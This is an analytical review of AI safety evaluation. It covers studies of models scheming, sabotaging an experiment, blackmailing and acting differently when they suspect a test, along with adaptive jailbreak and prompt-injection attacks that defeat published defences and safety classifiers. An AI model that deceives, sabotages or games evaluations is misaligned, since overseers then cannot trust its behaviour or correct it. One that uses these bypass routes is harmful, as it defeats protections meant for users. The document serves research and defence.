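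In 2025, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research to train models against scheming, then tested them on a broad held-out suite for covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information. According to eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The variety of tests makes it unlikely that the models had merely memorised a few scenarios, but it doesn't rule out that they recognised they were being tested.

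If the training only taught o3 to recognize some tests and behave perfectly on them, o3 would have to recognize about 97% of the cases in which it would otherwise have misbehaved to bring its misbehavior rate from 13% to 0.4%. Test recognition seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, but it could easily explain part of it. Even a partial effect matters when the measured rate is so low. If the true rate outside tests were 2%, the training would still have helped a great deal, but the remaining risk would be five times the rate measured in the test.

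Telling a model that it is deployed does not reliably stop it from suspecting a test. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, gave several models a system prompt saying that they were deployed, then asked whether they were being evaluated. The models said yes 15% to 55% of the time. Text written in the style of AI researchers raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary writing. The question itself may have made the models more suspicious, so these figures probably overstate how often they suspect a test unprompted.

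Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to do so. They could then make it behave in a test as it did with real users by adjusting its activations. This shows that a model can learn to treat tests differently, but not that ordinary safety training teaches it to. The same paper cites another study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Baek and colleagues argue that some models may misbehave in tests because they pick up on what safety researchers expect to find, in which case a test would overstate the danger.

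In Lynch and colleagues' scenario about the disputed experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs, and it sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). With so few runs, that difference is far too small to show an effect in either direction.

Sorting runs by whether the model says it suspects a test may misclassify some of them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer, each probe distinguished benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. But the models showed no sign of suspecting a test in at least 93.9% of their answers, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers would mention one. These results suggest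 that counting stated suspicions is a poor way to measure whether a model can tell benchmark questions from real users' messages. They don't prove that the models were hiding suspicion, because the probes may have detected only the style of benchmark questions and not a belief about being tested.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways the UK AI Security Institute measures whether a model recognizes tests. The institute searches the model's reasoning and answers for unprompted mentions of testing, and separately asks the model to distinguish test transcripts from real deployment transcripts. Using real transcripts helps show whether the task or the surrounding software reveals that it is a test. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often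 that the results were unreliable.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that a set of tests cannot show whether a model behaves well because it has overfitted to features of the tests or because it is deliberately adjusting its behaviour to suit them. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two, so the evidence has to come from outside the tests or from the model's internal workings.

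### Why the results differ, and what companies leave unchecked

OpenAI's study and Kutasov and colleagues both trained models on documents, but their results still differ after allowing for distance from the training data. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning and extended to the broader alignment assessment, whereas most of the effect disappeared in OpenAI's study.

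Anthropic's documents explain principles and reasons, while those from Tice and colleagues mostly describe an AI making a particular choice. Anthropic's later reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, which could reinforce what the documents taught, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Baines and colleagues provide some evidence that the later training matters. In a Gemma 4 model, midtraining increased charter-following by 34% when the later training used supervised examples, but by only 8% when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Separating the two explanations would require putting both sets of documents through both kinds of later training.

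Outsiders can't easily repeat these tests, because much of the material is private. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the comparison between honeypot and advice training on the same internal assessment, and one of OpenAI's chat tests uses private ChatGPT conversations. Tice and colleagues did release their models, documents and questions, which is why OpenAI could test the same idea. Anthropic and OpenAI also chose which tests to run and which results to publish.

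OpenAI trained one model for each of its three conditions, so a difference on a single chat test could also be due to chance in training. The same may be true of Anthropic's smaller effects, such as the fall from 22% to 15%, since Fraser and colleagues saw a range of nine points between small models that differed only in their random seed. Chance is much less likely to explain the falls to 3% and 1%.

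Anthropic benefits from showing that its newer models are safer, so its positive results need outside confirmation more than its negative ones do. Its finding that honeypot training generalised poorly is more credible because it reflects badly on Sonnet 4.5, a model the company had already released. OpenAI's negative result concerned a method that others had proposed, so OpenAI had less to lose by publishing it.

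Conditional misalignment makes the lack of access more serious. An outside tester who doesn't know what harmful examples were in the training data is unlikely to guess which cues to try. Dubiński and colleagues could find the cues because they had chosen the harmful data themselves.

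## Jailbreak and prompt-injection defences re-tested with new attacks

Outsiders can re-test a published defence against jailbreaks or prompt injection without knowing how its developers trained it, as long as they have access to the defended system and attacks that the developers didn't try. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, re-tests 12 defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers.

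### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers had mostly tested these defences on fixed lists of known attacks, or with general attack programs not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks. They chose gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search or human attackers for each defence, depending on which they thought most likely to work. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not just fooled the automatic scoring.

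| Type of defence | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Protective prompts | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
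| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Spotlighting marks which text the agent should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96% when it was re-tested with new attacks.

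These rates put an upper limit on how much the defences can have helped against the same attacks. Even if the search attack always works on an undefended agent, Spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate by less than five percentage points. For PIGuard, the limit is 29 points. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences and warn against comparing the rates, so the higher limit doesn't show that PIGuard is the best of the 12.

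More than 500 people also attacked AI agents in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human attackers 100%. This comparison favours the humans, because a challenge counted as beaten if any one of hundreds of people beat it. Still, a defence that survives a good automated attack may have weaknesses that people can find.

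### Differences between attacks, channels and system prompts

A defence can also look good because its developers tried too few existing attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into working code, then ran 30 attacks on ten models, with AdvBench requests and the same automated judge throughout. When each attack was run in its original setting, its success rate differed from the published one by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

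| Model | Average success rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

Half of the 30 attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, but one succeeded 82% of the time and another 51%. A tester who picked five attacks at random would have a 69% chance of missing both of these.

The strongest family of attacks also depended on the model. Attacks that try many candidate prompts succeeded 51% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 45% on GPT-4. Attacks that use the model's answers to improve the prompt succeeded 27% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 72% on GPT-4. A developer who tested a defence with only one family could therefore judge it very differently depending on the model. Fang and colleagues recommend using a small but diverse set of attacks.

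The same attack can succeed at very different rates depending on how it reaches the model. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* compares injections in a tool's output with the same injections in the tool's description, which tells the agent what the tool does. Switching the channel reversed which model was more vulnerable in 35 of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 models. The attack succeeded against Gemini-3-Flash 8.8% of the time through tool outputs and 74.6% through tool descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% through outputs and 6.8% through descriptions.

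GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks delivered through tool outputs, but the same attacks succeeded 29% of the time when delivered through tool descriptions. Most models had a much smaller gap. Testing only tool outputs understated the success rate on a model's more vulnerable channel by an average of 9.1 percentage points, but the median was only 1.4.

The same study tests versions of two of the prompting defences on three models. Repeating the user's request reduced the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%. Attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 54.6% of the time with this defence and 51.1% without it. Spotlighting did little on either channel. These attacks were fixed, so the developers could have discovered the problem without an adaptive attacker, by moving the attack to a different channel. A third defence, which withholds tools from the agent, stopped every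 attack on both channels, but it reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

A change in the system prompt can also make an attack stronger or weaker. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks for seven older open models, then added system prompts that gave the models a personality. One attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58% on Llama-2-7B, and another attack's rate fell from 54% to 2% on Llama-3.1-8B.

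In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personality prompts made the model more vulnerable than it was by default. We would expect about 17 or 18 by chance if the default were no safer or riskier than the other five settings.

The fall from 54% to 2% suggests how fixed attacks can make a defence look more effective than it is. Park and colleagues prepared the attack for the model without a personality prompt, and adding one nearly stopped the attack from working, although the prompt had nothing to do with safety. A protective prompt could cause a similar drop just by changing the context, and an attacker might undo that drop by preparing the attack again with the prompt in place. Developers could check for this by also testing an irrelevant prompt of about the same length.

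### The difference between variety and adaptivity

Testing a system on a varied but fixed set of attacks estimates how well it does on average against known attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for the attack that works best. The 30 jailbreaks tested on GPT-5.1 succeed 29.5% of the time on average, but an attacker who knew the results would choose the one that works 94% of the time. A new attack might work even more often, so 94% is a lower limit on the worst case.

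He, Wang and colleagues (June 2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested several defences on AgentDojo with fixed attacks and six kinds of adaptive attack. For each defence, they took the success rates of the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

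Part of this gap may come from the choice of test cases. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run. They chose those 40 from the cases where at least one fixed attack had succeeded against the undefended model, so the adaptive attacks had easier targets.

Comparing each defence with the undefended model on the same cases avoids this problem. The table shows this comparison for Qwen3-4B, using success rates averaged over all attacks of each type. RETA, the researchers' own defence, trains the model to reason about whether each tool call follows from the user's task before making the call.

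| Defence | Fixed attacks: success rate | Fixed attacks: reduction | Adaptive attacks: success rate | Adaptive attacks: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | – | 32.1% | – |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 30.0 points | 33.8% | −1.7 points |
| MELON | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 20.8% | 11.3 points |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 29.8 points | 12.5% | 19.6 points |
| RETA | 2.9% | 30.4 points | 2.9% | 29.2 points |

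The four defences look equally good against fixed attacks. Against adaptive attacks, PIGuard's benefit disappears, while MetaSecAlign retains about two thirds of its benefit and RETA retains nearly all of its own. The fixed attacks therefore produce a false gain for PIGuard and hide most of RETA's advantage over the other three.

MetaSecAlign's 12.5% is also far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reported. The two studies used different attacks and test cases, and 12.5% is an average over six attacks, some of them weak. An attack can be weak even if it is adaptive.

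Adaptive attacks can also lack variety, which matters when developers use them as training data. He et al. trained a model on fixed attacks and on examples from an adaptive attacker trained with reinforcement learning. The attacker mostly reused two templates that worked. After the model's training, the average success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one unfamiliar family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

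The researchers then rewarded the attacker for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding. Over five phases, the success rate of an unseen attack on models trained with the resulting examples fell from 50% to 20%. Without the reward for new strategies, it rose from 20% to 25%. This is weak evidence that the extra variety helped, because the two runs started at very different rates and ended only five points apart.

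### Low success rates in developers' own tests

Some developers now test their own defences with adaptive attacks and report that the defences still work. How much this proves depends on how strong the attacks are. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general language model to find and delete injected instructions before an agent reads the text. With GPT-4.1 as both the filter and the agent, the defence reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 54.5% to zero. The researchers then used an automated tool to develop attack templates against the defended agent and kept the five best, which succeeded 0.34% of the time.

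This attack was weak. On an agent without the defence, the five adapted templates succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 70% for templates that the same tool had developed without the defence in place. The filter also missed fewer of the adapted templates, 2.3% compared with 4.9% of the others. The 0.34% is therefore weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do. Nasr and colleagues did not include PromptArmor among the 12 defences they tested.

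The evidence for RETA is stronger. The most successful of the six adaptive attacks, a search based on the one from *The Attacker Moves Second*, worked in 23 of 40 cases (57.5%) with the undefended Qwen3-4B and in 3 of 40 (7.5%) with RETA. This is a large reduction, but the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the true rate with RETA runs from about 2% to 20%.

RETA's low rate comes with lower task completion. Under adaptive attack, the agent completed 55.8% of its users' tasks, compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign and 57.5% with no defence. He and colleagues found that RETA sometimes refuses to use outside data that the task requires. They also chose and ran all the attacks on their own defence, so an outside re-test would be useful here too.

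### Success rates at different attack budgets

Testing with very strong attacks can cause the opposite error. Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have a lot of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take. This assumption is standard in computer security. They argue that a defence that fails after 24 hours on a cluster of graphics processors does not provide the kind of security encryption does. But with that much computing power, attackers eventually break almost any imperfect defence. This ceiling effect can hide a real increase in the effort an attack requires.

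Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then

S(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The table shows what happens if a defence reduces p from 5% to 0.5%.

| Attempts | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 92% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Practically 100% | 99% |

The attacker now needs 200 attempts on average instead of 20. A test that allows 50 attempts shows a 70-point gain, while a test that allows 1,000 shows almost none. Plotting S(k) against k avoids choosing a single budget. Here, the defence moves the curve to the right by a factor of about ten, although both curves eventually approach 100%.

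Google DeepMind published measurements of this kind in November 2026 in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The tests used 100 scenarios in which an attacker tried to make an AI agent use a tool unrelated to its task. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared what they learned and could make up to 320 queries per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt.

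| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash as attacker, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly harder to attack than Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the size of the improvement depends on the attacker and its query budget. The improvement is 62 points with the weaker attacker. With the stronger attacker, it is 31 points at 150 queries and 9 points at the full budget. A developer who reported only the 9-point result would miss most of the improvement. But the weaker attacker is a poor choice for testing Gemini 4 Argon, because it never succeeds and so makes the model look invulnerable.

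Gemini 4 Argon's 66% resistance would probably have been lower if the attacker had been allowed more queries. The attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios within the first 150 queries and in another 21 within the next 170, so successes showed no sign of levelling off.

The number of queries per scenario also does not reflect what the attacker learned from earlier scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any saved strategies, the target resisted in 35% of scenarios at 150 queries. When the attacker could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios, the target resisted in only 5%. The attacker's budget should therefore include the work of finding those strategies.

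These rates don't apply directly to Google's products. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the protections outside the model, and the actions they tried to cause were mostly harmless, so a model had less reason to refuse. They left the protections on in a separate test of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using a different attacker with only 25 queries. It succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six scenarios. Too much changed between the two tests to tell how much the protections helped.

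Some summaries of the effort an attack takes can also be misleading. He et al. report that successful attacks took a median of 19 rounds on RETA and 11 on MetaSecAlign. These medians leave out attacks that never succeeded, which were more common with RETA, so they probably understate the difference in effort. The amount of work in a round also varies between attacks. Separate curves for each kind of attack, with every attempt included, would avoid both problems.

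The part of the curve that matters depends on the attacker's situation. Someone with a private copy of an open model can keep trying as long as they can pay for computing. Someone who attacks a company's service may lose their account after a few suspicious requests, and someone who plants an injection on a web page may never see how the agent responded. But an injection that works once may work on many other users, so it can be worthwhile for the attacker even if the first success takes a lot of effort.

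## Safety classifiers on public prompts, new prompts and live traffic

A safety classifier can fail even without an adaptive attacker if the prompts it receives differ from those its developers used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

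Young suggests that the classifiers' training data may have included the public prompts (contamination), but acknowledges that the experiment can't prove this. The public and new prompts also differed in ways other than novelty.

### Class balance, style and labels

Harmless prompts made up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that never flags anything would be 38% accurate on the public set and 7% accurate on the new one, although it detects nothing in either. (The rows of the study's dataset table add up to 610 harmless prompts, while the printed total is 510. The published accuracies fit 510, so one row is probably 100 too high.)

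Young also gives each classifier's accuracy on all harmful prompts combined, which is enough to estimate how many it caught in each set. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
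| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points almost entirely because the class balance changed. It caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught a far smaller share of the new harmful prompts, so class balance can't explain their drops in accuracy.

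Granite's drop was small, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts in either set. It also got a third of the harmless ones wrong, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard. Some of its errors came from answering the prompt instead of labelling it, which it did in 11% of its responses. Granite may still have been better than Qwen3Guard at catching the new attacks, but part of that advantage could come from flagging more prompts overall.

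The new prompts also differed in style. Many present a request as business or academic work, whereas the prompts in JailbreakBench, one of the public sources, mostly state harmful aims openly. Averaged over the classifiers, the error rate was 97% for the business framing and 77% for the research framing. But some public prompts were also hard to classify, with error rates of 55% to 57% on two public collections of jailbreaks, compared with 9% to 28% on JailbreakBench's categories.

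Some of the labels are debatable too, although the annotators agreed closely with one another. The new set labels a question about which household chemicals people should never mix as harmful, along with a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family. A classifier may well be right to pass both. Removing the 20 prompts about policy edge cases and mental health crises would raise Qwen3Guard's detection rate on new prompts to 43% at most, so disputed labels in those two categories explain little of its drop. The prompts' author also chose styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed, which introduces a bias that is harder to measure.

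Varying the instruction template instead of the prompts would not have revealed this problem. When Young ran five of the classifiers with seven different templates, Qwen3Guard was the most stable, with its accuracy changing by only one percentage point. It also had the largest drop on new prompts, even though the paper proposes this kind of stability as a possible sign of good generalisation.

A researcher could separate the causes by writing new requests in the plain style of the public ones and rewriting the public ones in a professional style. Each harmful request would need a harmless counterpart in the same style. If a classifier misses more of the new plain requests than of the public plain ones, familiarity is the more likely cause. If it catches the public requests but misses the rewritten versions, the cause is style. Testing contamination directly would require training the same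 classifier with and without the public prompts.

### Unseen topics, datasets and formats

Researchers who train their own classifiers know what the training data contained, so they can remove part of it on purpose. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a classifier with 86 million parameters on the public dataset WildGuardMix, and another on the same data without four randomly chosen risk topics. They scored both with F1, which combines recall (the share of harmful prompts caught) with precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful):

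F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, changed by less than 1.5 points for three of the four removed topics (misinformation, fraud and violence) but fell from 87.3 to 62.2 for copyright. The classifier had apparently learned something about harmful requests that carried over to most topics it had not seen. Copyright also differed from other harms in the HarmBench analysis described earlier, perhaps because a request for copyrighted text can look like any other request for text.

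Islam and Surdeanu call the F1 score of 62.2 reasonable for an unseen topic, but F1 makes the loss look smaller than it was. If the copyright score covers only harmful prompts, precision is 100% and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from about 77% to 45%. The experiment also changed only the topic, since the test prompts still came from WildGuardMix, with the same mix of sources and writing styles.

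Moving to a different dataset changes those too. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) trained three versions of a larger classifier, LR-Guard, each on a different dataset, and tested every version on all three datasets. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Training data | AEGIS2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
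|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On the same test set, classifiers trained on a different dataset score 6 to 15 points lower than the classifier trained on the matching one. That loss is real but much smaller than Qwen3Guard's. The second row appears to show a larger loss, because the classifier trained on WildGuardMix drops 20 points on ToxicChat, which consists of real users' prompts. That figure overstates the effect of training on a different dataset, since even the classifier trained on ToxicChat reached only 83.7 there.

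F1 also depends on how common harmful prompts are, and they make up less than 7% of ToxicChat. The small classifier that Islam and Surdeanu trained on ToxicChat caught 89.5% of its harmful prompts, but only 54% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, for an F1 of 67. These figures imply a false positive rate of nearly 6%. If half the test prompts were harmful, the same miss rate and false positive rate would give an F1 of about 92.

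Even an unseen dataset can contain familiar prompts. About one in ten AEGIS2.0 test prompts has a near-copy in WildGuardMix's training data, by Islam and Surdeanu's measure of shared vocabulary. Familiar prompts may also explain LR-Guard's best result on unseen data. After training on WildGuardMix, it caught 96.7% of the attacks in WildJailbreak, but six of the eight people who made WildGuardMix also worked on WildJailbreak, so the two datasets may be more alike than their separate names suggest.

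Standard tests can hide large differences between classifiers. Islam and Surdeanu's largest model had an F1 of 87.5 on AEGIS2.0 when trained on that dataset, and 87.7 on WildGuardMix when trained on that one. But of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the AEGIS2.0 version flagged 55 and the WildGuardMix version flagged 4. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) reports a similar result for rules that an operator writes for a particular application, such as a ban on tax advice. Two existing classifiers, WildGuard and Aegis 2.0, had average F1 scores of 83.2 and 83.7 on standard safety tests, but on custom rules WildGuard scored 68.8 and Aegis 2.0 scored 83.2.

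The same study shows how standard tests can hide the drawback of training a classifier on shorter reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues trained one classifier to write out its full reasoning and another to write a single sentence. Both scored 84.1 on the standard tests, but on custom rules the classifier with full reasoning scored 87.8 and the one with shorter reasoning scored 85.4.

A change of format can hurt a safety classifier's performance more than a change of dataset. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on records of AI agents at work and on two sets of policy violations. They also trained their own classifier, UniGuard, starting from the smallest Qwen3Guard model. The training data presented 1,000 cases in up to five formats: prompt, response, conversation, agent record and record of several agents working together.

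| Classifier | Main training format | Agent records, F1 | PolicyGuardBench, F1 | DynaBench, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | Prompts and responses | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Prompts and responses | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| AgentDoG-4B | Agent records | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | Five formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

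On eight standard tests of prompts and responses, UniGuard's F1 averaged 0.35 points lower than the model it started from. A developer who ran only those tests would have concluded that the new training had no effect or made the classifier slightly worse.

However, the size of the gain on agent records is uncertain. If half the records are unsafe, a classifier that flags every record has an F1 of 66.7, slightly above UniGuard's score. F1 alone therefore can't show whether UniGuard learned to distinguish safe records from unsafe ones, but separate false positive and false negative rates would. The test also differs less from UniGuard's training data than from that of the prompt classifiers, because UniGuard was trained on agent records in other layouts.

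### Constitutional Classifiers in tests and in use

Anthropic has tested one family of classifiers on synthetic prompts, paid attackers and real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a constitution, which here means a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to generate harmful and harmless examples, and the researchers add variety with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. They then train one classifier to read the user's input and another to read the answer as the model writes it. The second classifier can stop the answer partway.

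These classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, methods that extract detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field such as chemical or biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that evaluates each answer together with its prompt. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, much like the setup for Gemini's probes.

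| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Paid attackers, about 4,700 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| 2025 prototype | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused |
| 2025 updated version | Synthetic jailbreaks | Success fell from 86% to under 5% |
| 2025 updated version | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Refusals rose by 0.38 points |
| Later version of the 2025 design | Paid attackers, 695,000 queries | Four universal jailbreaks |
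| Two-stage version without a probe | Paid attackers, 569,000 queries | No universal jailbreak |
| Two-stage version without a probe | Outside experts with automated tools | Universal jailbreaks |
| 2026 production version | Paid attackers, about 1,700 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| 2026 production version | A month of production traffic | 0.05% flagged |

The two best-known results from 2025, thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak and a 0.38-point rise in refusals, come from different systems. The prototype withstood the attackers but refused too much ordinary traffic to be usable as a product. The updated version had a usable refusal rate but used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the false positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%, and attackers had not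 specifically targeted that version either.

Later tests suggest that the prototype's high refusal rate had mattered. Cunningham and colleagues set classifiers of the older design to refuse about 0.1% of the user conversations in a public collection, and paid attackers then found four methods that worked on every target question. The attackers estimated that these methods took an average of 27 hours to find. The different threshold is a plausible reason for the contrast with the prototype, although the protected model and the classifiers had also changed.

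Anthropic also ran a public challenge in February 2025 with a version of the classifier aimed at chemical weapons. Within about a week, four participants had passed all eight levels, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. This was hard to predict from the low success rate on synthetic jailbreaks because that rate is an average over thousands of attempts.

The synthetic prompts were more informative about the average effect. On a sample of prompts from the prototype's attackers, success fell from about 14% without classifiers to 0.5% with them. That is a drop of about 13.5 points, compared with at least 81 on the synthetic prompts, but in both cases the classifiers stopped roughly 95% of otherwise successful attacks. The attackers' prompts probably had a low success rate without classifiers because many of these prompts changed the meaning of the question to get past the filter.

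The clearest disagreement is between the results of the paid attackers and those of the outside experts, because both groups tested the same two-stage system. The paid attackers found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. The experts found some, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort. The 1,700 hours of paid attacks on the production version are therefore weak evidence about whether such experts could jailbreak it.

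Cunningham and colleagues also count high-risk vulnerabilities, which are methods that get a model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older design and one in 198,000 queries to the production version. The production version's rate is almost four times lower, but with so few cases, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 15% of the time if the two were equally secure. That calculation also treats an attacker's linked attempts as independent. The three designs that judge prompts and answers together had eight such vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries combined, which is somewhat better evidence that judging them together helped.

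An attacker who gets past a classifier can still end up with worse answers than an unprotected model would give. Two of the methods that got past the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Counting every bypass as a complete failure would miss this part of the classifiers' benefit.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025, but their own table gives 0.073% for the older design. By that figure, refusals fell by about a third. Two intermediate versions, at 0.038% and 0.036%, refused less often than the production version. The saving in compute is much clearer. The updated 2025 version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, while Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that its successor adds about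 1%.

### Why false positives dominate when attacks are rare

The refusal rate matters so much because nearly all live traffic is harmless. If a share π of exchanges are attacks, and a classifier catches a share r of them and wrongly flags a share f of everything else, then the share of its flags that are correct is

πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

The true share of attacks is unknown, but suppose for illustration that one exchange in 100,000 is an attack and the classifier catches 95% of attacks. Ten million exchanges would then contain 100 attacks.

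| False positive rate | Attacks caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 95 | 38,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |

On a test set that was half attacks, more than 99% of the flags would be correct at either false positive rate, and the two classifiers would look nearly identical. In live use, the second wrongly refuses 33,000 fewer people, so a balanced test set hides most of the harm from false positives. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would catch four more attacks. Those four could matter more than all the wrongful refusals if the attacks concern weapons, so these counts alone aren't enough to choose which error to reduce.

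It also explains the two-stage design. The production version's probe passes 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which would be far too many exchanges to refuse. The second stage clears about 99% of them, so the probe's false positives add computing time instead of causing refusals. The probe can therefore use a low threshold and miss fewer attacks.

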